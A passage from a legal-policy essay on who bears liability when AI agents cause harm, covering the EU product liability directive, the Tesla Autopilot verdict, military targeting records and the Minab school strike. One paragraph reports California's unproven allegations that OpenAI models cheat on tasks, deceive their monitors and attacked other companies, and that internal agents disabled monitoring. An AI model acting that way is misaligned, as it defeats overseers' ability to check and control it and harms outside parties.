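A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent without the developer's consent. If the property company adapted the heating agent to run the building's lifts, product safety law would determine whether the change was substantial. Where that law sets no test, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also increase the danger or change its nature. If the change qualified, the company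 would be liable for the modified agent unless it proved that the defect was in a part it had not affected. Choosing an ordinary setting would not normally be a substantial modification.

The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. According to the directive's notes, an update has this effect only if it is substantial, and continuous learning by an AI system can also amount to a substantial modification. Early cases may therefore depend on which version of the agent was running and how much it had changed.

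### Proving a defect

Suppose the heating agent's flood also ruined the furniture of a tenant in a flat downstairs. She has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the developer has most of the evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand, rather than as a million lines of logs.

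The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

The safety rules include any legal duty to build logging into a product. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, a developer that ignores them may therefore also find it harder to defend a lawsuit.

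The directive helps the tenant even if she cannot explain what went wrong inside the model. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect was likely, or that the defect was a likely cause of the flood. The developer can still rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that the property company had switched off a working temperature limit.

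The directive covers disclosure of evidence by defendants and leaves disclosure by others to national law, so if she sues only the developer, she may not get the property company's record of who gave the agent its permissions. The developer's files might show that the model behaved as intended, but not who let it control the heating.

### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive gives a right to compensation only to people, not companies, although an insurer that has paid a person can take over that person's claim. It does not cover many of the losses that AI agents are most likely to cause.

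| Loss from a defective agent | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flood ruins the tenant's furniture | Yes | It is private property, and there is no minimum amount |
| The flood ruins €60,000 of stock in the shop | No | The shopkeeper uses it only for her work |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless they can restore them free of charge | The directive covers private data |
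| An agent deletes a firm's customer database | No | The firm uses the data professionally |
| The payment agent sends €40,000 to a fraudster | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A recruitment agent rejects people because of their race | No | Discrimination alone does not count |

The directive also covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It leaves other legal claims intact, so the shopkeeper can still sue for negligence and the supplier can still rely on its contract, but neither gets the directive's help with evidence.

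### National laws and the withdrawn directive

A directive works through national laws, and EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany has done so. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the new German law applies from that day, expressly covers software and AI, and can make manufacturers liable for missing security updates. By June, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania and Croatia had published draft bills, according to Jones Day. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many other countries were making no progress and that the published drafts already differed. A claimant therefore has to check whether her country has passed its law.

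If a country is late in writing the directive into its national law, a claimant usually cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for the delay. The delay would most harm claimants whose cases depend on the directive's new presumptions.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people suing over carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Companies could have used it too, and it would have covered any loss that national law compensates. Both the shopkeeper and someone unfairly rejected by a recruitment agent could have benefited.

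The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after saying it expected no agreement. In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described renewed calls for liability rules from several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss. Nobody can claim damages under the AI Act, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that it already deals with the risks of autonomous agents.

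### How an American jury divided the blame

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

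In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had overridden the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million of this. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides Tesla's share into $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

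Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in the summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), and no decision seems to have followed. The Chamber objects that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the driver was mainly responsible. But a jury can find that a company's conduct was bad enough to punish even if someone else's was worse.

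Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

A jury that divides fault by percentage can blame a careless user without excusing a dangerous design, but the victims must then collect the other 67% from a driver who may have far less money than Tesla. Under the EU directive, another person's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, so if the car was defective, victims of the same crash could claim all their compensation from Tesla, which might then try to recover some of it from McGee.

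### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some of the blame in advance instead of leaving a jury to divide it afterwards. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat cannot be convicted of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The company answers instead to a regulator, which can fine it, demand changes or suspend the authorisation. The driver remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must take over when the car issues a proper request. The company and some of its managers can be prosecuted if they hide or falsify safety information.

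Compensation works separately. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. The victim doesn't have to wait for the two companies to settle their dispute.

The government plans to have the 2024 Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027. The Act would protect someone in Vasquez's position only if the car was authorised to drive itself. The driver still has a duty to watch the road in a test car that needs a safety driver, or in a car using a driver-assistance system like Autopilot.

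This model suits driving because officials can define and test the task, and because the car can record when control passes between it and the driver. It would be harder to use for a payment agent, because the developer and the deployer both influence the agent's behaviour throughout. A regulator could still use part of the model by authorising agents for narrow tasks, such as running a heating system within fixed temperatures, and making a named company responsible for them.

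### California's suit and the gap for model developers

Product liability law works best after a product has been sold, but OpenAI had not released the main model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco over the risks of developing such models.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He also says its models cheat on tasks, deceive the systems that monitor them and have attacked other companies. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) adds the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that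 Bonta counts the attack among 80 known incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

California wants the judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. It relies partly on public nuisance, a doctrine about unreasonable interference with rights that the whole public shares. So the state doesn't have to point to a customer or a defective product. Californian courts have applied the doctrine broadly, and three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead paint. Other courts are more cautious, and in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit combines public nuisance with negligence and strict liability, and also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

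OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Other laboratories' practices are relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but a whole industry can be careless. Bonta uses OpenAI's reports as evidence against it, citing its disclosure that agents inside the company were able to disable monitoring. If disclosing problems makes a company easier to sue, others may publish less, unless the law requires disclosure or courts give credit for it.

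The Hugging Face case supports Rossini's argument of 2 December 2026 that liability gaps remain, especially for model developers. Hugging Face is a company, so it has no claim of its own under the EU directive. A model a developer uses only inside its American laboratory may also never go on the EU market or into service there. Hugging Face could sue for negligence in the United States, but it would have to prove what care a developer owes to strangers during testing. California's AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but it doesn't settle what care the developer owes.

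### Caps, indemnities and insurance

A court decides who owes the victim. Contracts and insurance can then move the loss to someone else. A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other, often to a year's fees. Under an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's losses, such as the cost of claims by outsiders. Insurance policies may exclude certain causes of loss.

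Suppose a brewery uses an agent to run its refrigeration. The developer issues an update that makes the agent slow to react to pressure alarms, and the brewery has let the agent override a safety limit. Ammonia escapes and ruins $1 million of cheese at the dairy next door. A court finds the developer 40% responsible and the brewery 60%. The developer's contract caps its liability to the brewery at $50,000. The brewery's insurance covers its losses above the first $100,000.

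| What happens | Developer pays | Brewery pays | Insurer pays | Dairy is left without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes the dairy only its own share | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| The dairy claims everything from the brewery, and the cap limits what the brewery can recover | $50,000 | $100,000 | $850,000 | $0 |
| The same, but the policy excludes AI | $50,000 | $950,000 | $0 | $0 |
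| Each owes only its own share, the policy excludes AI, and the brewery has just $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| The same, but the dairy can claim the full amount from either company | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |

The cap does not bind the dairy, which never signed the contract. It only stops the brewery from recovering the developer's full 40% share, assuming that its wording covers such claims. The developer then pays 5% of a loss for which it was 40% responsible. An indemnity could reduce the developer's payment to nothing. If the brewery had promised to cover outsiders' claims against the developer, the brewery or, if the policy allowed it, the insurer would have to pay the $400,000 in the first row.

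The EU directive forbids contracts from limiting what an injured person can claim. If the ammonia had injured a neighbour's lungs, she could recover full compensation from the developer of a defective agent despite the cap. The two companies could still agree which of them would ultimately bear the cost. The directive specifically allows a larger company that builds a small firm's software into its product to agree not to pursue that firm if the software is defective.

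Insurers have their own doubts about AI. Douglas writes in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that models fail unpredictably, which makes it hard to establish foreseeability and causation. Insurers also worry that one bad update could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The brewery should ask whether its policy covers physical damage from an agent's actions, claims by outsiders and promises to indemnify the developer.

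Insurance can also make an accident less likely. An insurer might offer the brewery a lower premium for installing a pressure valve that the agent cannot override, or refuse cover without one. If the policy excludes such an accident, the brewery loses both the payout and the insurer's incentive to prevent it.

### Whether liability makes developers more careful

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that developers have a financial reason to test for risks and build protections before release if they expect to pay for harm. Suppose a fault in a model costs 2,000 customers an average of $5,000 each per year, or $10 million in total, and the developer could repair it for $1 million. No single customer would pay for the repair, and many would not know about the fault. If the developer has to cover the losses, the repair costs it much less than leaving the fault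 in place. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear all these risks themselves.

Political support for this argument has grown in Washington. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. But legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents settle how developers and users should share liability, which makes it hard for developers to plan for their legal duties.

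One objection is that the developer may be the wrong party to hold liable. The brewery knew that its pipes contained ammonia, and it could have installed a valve for perhaps $3,000. If the developer always paid, the brewery would have less reason to do so. This is a strong argument against making developers pay for everything, but a weak one against making them liable for defects, since a court can still hold the brewery responsible for the permissions it chose.

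Liability can also drive useful products off the market. A prescribing agent might prevent 50 hospital admissions a year and cause five. The five patients could sue, while the 50 may never know that the agent helped them. Lawsuits in the United States led several manufacturers of childhood vaccines to stop production. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without a normal lawsuit. A similar fund might suit a medical agent with a proven benefit. It would be a poor model for an ordinary payment agent, because a tax that is the same for every developer gives none of them a reason to do better than the others.

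*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, who thinks it is too early to apply ordinary tort law to AI and fears that differing state rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers most. Weil warns that a federal ban on state rules would leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's concern about 50 sets of rules is reasonable, but a single national standard would address it better than leaving victims to pay.

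Very large disasters are the hardest case because the developer can't pay for them. If a developer worth $10 billion could cause a $1 trillion disaster, the threat of a lawsuit makes it consider only 1% of the possible harm. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil accepts that existing tort law does too little to deter such harms. He has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the risk of a much larger one, while the company still exists to pay. Courts would need good evidence of the larger risk, or a developer could pay a fortune for a disaster that was never likely.

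## How one oversight record counts in military and civil cases

Armed forces buy AI agents from companies, so one log may be used as evidence in both a criminal trial and a lawsuit over the same deaths. An entry that is enough to win the lawsuit may be of little use to the prosecutor, because criminal and civil courts decide different questions and require different amounts of proof.

| | Command responsibility | Negligence | Strict liability |
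|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A military or civilian superior, personally | Any person or company that owed the victim a duty of care | Whoever the rule names, such as a product's manufacturer |
| What they must have known | That subordinates were committing crimes, or enough that they should have found out | Nothing in particular, if a reasonable person would have foreseen this kind of harm | Nothing, though the limits of scientific knowledge can be a defence |
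| What control they needed | Effective control over the people who committed the crimes | The ability to take a precaution that would probably have prevented the harm | Usually only that they made the product or ran the activity |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not, in English and American courts | The same, but the claimant does not have to prove fault |
| Remedy | Prison, and sometimes reparations | Compensation, and in some countries punitive damages | Compensation |

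Criminal trials do little to compensate victims. After the ICC convicted Katanga over the attack on Bogoro, it held him liable for $1 million in reparations, but he had no money. The court awarded each of 297 victims a symbolic $250, plus collective support such as housing assistance.

### What following a standard is worth in court

A defendant that followed a recognised standard will want credit for it. How much it gets depends on the law that applies.

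In an ordinary negligence case, following a standard or common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey after their captains, who had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A deployer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could similarly lose if its reviewers missed most errors and it never checked whether they were catching them.

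Some laws create a presumption in the defendant's favour. A developer that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act, but this does not protect it from a lawsuit. Texas law goes further and presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question, although the claimant can argue that the standard was inadequate. No such standard exists for AI agents in general, and NIST's guidance does not count because it is voluntary.

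Htin would start from the opposite presumption. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could prove it had followed a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI risk framework. This would help claimants who cannot see inside a model. But both documents explain how to manage risk and do not set a required level of safety, so a developer with complete paperwork could rebut the presumption even if it had sold a dangerous agent.

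A safe harbour gives stronger protection. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies that followed a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against claims that poor security led to a data breach. Htin cites the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act as a safe harbour for developers who follow NIST's framework. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce that act, so the safe harbour protects developers from the state's penalties but not from a victim's negligence claim.

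Under strict liability, following a voluntary standard is usually no defence. The EU's revised product liability rules excuse a manufacturer if the law required the defective feature, but not if the manufacturer chose to follow a standard. Likewise, completing every step of an approval procedure would not excuse an officer who knew that the target was a school.

Breaking a rule can count against a company even if no law required the rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) describes a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan by Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted Nayeb, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and sued Fluor. Base policy required Fluor to escort workers like Nayeb and keep them in constant view outside their work sites.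 Fluor relied on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran, and nobody noticed for nearly an hour that Nayeb was missing. The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Hencely could therefore cite written rules that Fluor had accepted and an official finding that it had broken them.

A company's own policy can have a similar effect. Many American courts let a jury treat a breach of it as evidence of carelessness, though the company can argue that the policy demanded more than the law does. A published policy is also a promise to customers. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the hotel company Wyndham, alleging in part that its data security was worse than it had promised on its website. Wyndham settled in 2015 and agreed to regular security audits.

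It is safer for a company to write rules that staff can follow, and to record who approved each exception and why, than to write as few rules as possible. A company with no rule about testing updates, for example, would still have to explain to a court why it had none.

### One record of a mistaken strike

Suppose a contractor supplies an army with an agent that studies satellite images and radio signals and recommends targets. The contract requires the contractor to repeat its accuracy tests after every model update. The log contains these entries:

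- **1 May:** The contractor installs a new model version. It records no tests afterwards.
- **3 May:** An army analyst reports that the new version has marked two bakeries as ammunition stores, apparently because of the heat from their ovens. The report goes to the contractor and to the colonel in charge.
- **4 May:** Someone opens the report from the colonel's account. Nobody replies.
- **6 May, 14:10:00:** The agent recommends striking another building as an ammunition store.
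- **6 May, 14:11:30:** A captain approves the strike after opening only the agent's summary.

The building is a bakery, and 19 civilians die.

The log is weak evidence that the captain committed a war crime. The summary described an ammunition store, and he never received the analyst's report, so he probably made an honest mistake. Ninety seconds suggests haste but not an intention to kill civilians. If army rules required him to check a second source, though, the log proves he didn't, and a military court could punish him for neglecting his duty. He might answer that his superiors gave him 40 targets to decide on that afternoon. Investigators would also need a record of his workload to test that defence.

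The analyst's report is much more damaging to the colonel, because it indicates that she knew about the fault two days before the strike. But command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate, and there may not have been one. Prosecutors would do better to charge her with neglecting her own duty.

They would also have to prove that she opened the report herself. Suppose her aide knew her password, and the court thinks it 80% likely that she, not the aide, opened it. A civil court could treat that as proved, but a criminal court would have to acquit her if the case depended on it.

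In a case against the contractor, the missing tests show that it breached its contract and was probably careless. If investigators rerun the images from 6 May through both versions of the model and only the new one marks the bakery, the families can link the untested update to the deaths. The contractor also had three days to withdraw the update after the analyst's report. The contractor will probably blame the captain and the colonel, which could greatly reduce what the families recover. If a jury put 70% of the fault on the army, and local law made each party pay only its own share, the families would collect 30% of their losses from the contractor and might get nothing from the army.

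The state can be responsible even if no officer committed a crime. Together, the entries show that the army received a specific warning, kept using the agent and did not verify the target properly. This conduct probably violated the laws of war.

### The strike on the Minab school

American officers may face these questions over a real attack. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, which had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). More than 120 of the dead were children (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026).

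The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike on an Iranian school. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the school as a target. It also reported that investigators had found outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. EconoTimes describes AI's role as unresolved.

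Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the laws of war is a war crime. Human Rights Watch concludes that the United States violated these laws even if nobody meant to hit a school, because it had to take all feasible precautions and clearly did not. The UN mission went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

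Whether careless officers can be guilty of that crime depends largely on how much a court infers from their carelessness. An analysis on the legal website Lawfare argues that US forces may have broken the law if they failed to update their lists of protected sites, and that officers who were reckless enough may be war criminals. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but says a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It considers the failure in this strike so obvious that the people who chose the target could hardly deny accepting the risk. That conclusion goes too far without the targeting records, because an officer who trusted an old file may never have realised there was a risk.

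Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) proposes a lesser charge, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code. In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), Orenstein explains that prosecutors would only have to prove that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. This looks like the most realistic route, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, and "reasonable grounds" can justify an investigation but not a conviction. But a dereliction charge would understate the harm if the evidence showed that someone knew the building was a school.

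### Barriers to a civil claim

The bakery victims' families would have great difficulty suing the army. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state without its consent. The United States consented to many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but the act excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime or from events in a foreign country. Courts in the victims' own country usually must respect the immunity too. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes.

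Some states hear such claims anyway. Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, reports in *‘They never came home’* (2026) on the first civil hearing in Tehran for the Minab families. Even if the families win a judgment against the United States, they will struggle to collect it, because other countries would normally protect American state property.

A contractor does not automatically share the government's immunity, but it may have its own defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, a design the government had required. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocks such a claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government about the dangers. An older case, *Yearsley*, protects contractors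 who do exactly what the government validly authorised.

Lower courts had extended this protection to almost anything a contractor did as part of combat operations under military command. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three and allowed Hencely's claims to proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. The court compared Fluor's contract to a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling power but not how to build the unit, so the manufacturer can meet the order and still obey state safety law.

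The bakery contractor would probably lose the defence, because it broke an instruction to test the update. If the army had ordered it to install the update immediately without tests, the defence would be much stronger. Many contracts will fall between these two cases. An army might ask for 200 recommendations a day and leave the contractor to decide how to train the model, which is closer to the air conditioner example than to the helicopter one. Because of the requirement to warn, a contractor that knew its agent mistook ovens for explosives and told nobody could not rely on the army's approval of the design.

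In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, so a jury might have to judge how commanders balanced risks in a war zone. That worry is serious, because a jury in the bakery case would have to consider whether 90 seconds was reasonable, and lawyers would want to question the colonel. But under the lower courts' rule, even a contractor that had disobeyed the army would have owed its victims nothing.

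Congress could still change the result. The options listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) include blocking such suits by statute, as Congress did for contractors in atomic weapons tests, and protecting only contractors who follow specific government commands. If the ruling stands, taxpayers may bear part of the cost, because contractors are expected to reconsider their prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

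Hencely, an American soldier, sued under South Carolina law. Foreign civilians recently lost another way to sue, the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring some claims over violations of international law. Three Iraqis who survived torture at Abu Ghraib prison sued the contractor CACI under the statute in 2008, and a jury awarded them $42 million in 2024. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco v. Doe* that the statute does not support modern human rights claims, and on 28 August an appeals court overturned the award, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

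The appeals court ordered a dismissal without prejudice, as the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) reports. The men could therefore, in principle, file a different kind of claim. But they suffered the abuse in 2003, and most negligence claims expire within a few years. The bakery families would need to sue promptly for negligence, in a court with jurisdiction over the contractor. That court might apply the law of the country where the bakery stood.

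They would also need the log, and the army might refuse to release it. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who died in the crash of a military plane asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that disclosure would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which the government declassified decades later, described poor maintenance. A judge should therefore at least read a secret log privately before deciding whether the army may withhold it.

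### State responsibility and payments to victims

Under international law, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must compensate for violations of the laws of war if the case demands it. It remains responsible even if the captain was careless or disobeyed orders. It is also responsible for what a contractor does on its instructions or under its direction. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for prosecutions and for reparation, including compensation, for the Minab victims.

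In practice, states usually make such claims against each other, so victims depend on their own government to act for them. The International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of Congo $325 million for Uganda's conduct in a war that had ended almost 20 years earlier.

States sometimes pay compensation without admitting liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, but it denied legal liability. Families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not.

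Payments to individual families are usually much smaller. In Iraq, American commanders could normally offer up to $2,500 for a death. In August 2021 an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, a mistake that Scharf and Bazzy attribute to overreliance on data. The Pentagon later offered money to the relatives but disciplined nobody.

Voluntary payments can reach a family within weeks, and the family does not have to prove fault. But the army that caused the harm decides who is eligible and how much to pay for each death, and the family cannot appeal to a court. The bakery log could help if the army had to show it to an independent panel that set the payment. The panel would not need to decide whether the captain committed a crime.

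### Whether one standard could serve both fields

One standard could cover who has authority over an agent, what people must record, and when an approval expires. A named person with the power to suspend the agent must answer by a deadline, whether the concern is the analyst's report about the bakeries or a complaint about a payment agent. In the bakery case, the colonel and the contractor could each have assumed the other was handling the problem.

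The same record could be used in both civil and military cases if it showed what each person saw. A civil court may only need to know that the army received a report of a fault, but a criminal court needs to know that the report reached the commander herself. Htin proposes a central database of AI failures. Once it held enough reports of a fault, a developer could no longer call that fault unforeseeable. The same reports could show that a commander should have known about the fault, unless the army kept them secret from her too.

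Renewed approval also works in both military and civil cases. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices describe software changes in advance, along with how they will test them and what could go wrong. Htin suggests adapting this to AI generally. An army could approve updates to its targeting agent in advance if the contractor tested each one on images of bakeries, clinics and schools, and reported the results before installation.

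Criminal guilt cannot depend on the same checklist. If every breach were a crime, a tired captain who skipped one field would be a criminal. An officer who knew the building was a bakery could go free by filling in every field, if following the checklist were a complete defence. Fear of prosecution may also make people record less. The US Air Force deals with this by investigating serious crashes twice. It promises witnesses confidentiality in the safety investigation so that they will speak openly, but not in the separate legal investigation.

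When an agent at a retailer or a hospital causes a death, something has gone wrong. A military commander, however, may lawfully kill enemy fighters, and may go ahead with an attack she expects to kill civilians if their deaths would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. An approval threshold based only on the number of deaths would therefore stop some lawful strikes and allow some unlawful ones. A military record needs to include the purpose of the attack and the expected civilian harm, which a payment agent's log does not need.

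An army also cannot put a price on harm as a company does. The retailer could reasonably skip reviews that cost more than they saved, but the laws of war require commanders to take all feasible precautions. Time and staff affect what is feasible, but a commander may not skip a check simply because compensation would be cheaper. If an army used the retailer's formula at $2,500 a death, it would value a 1% risk of killing the 19 people in the bakery at only $475 and skip any check that cost more.
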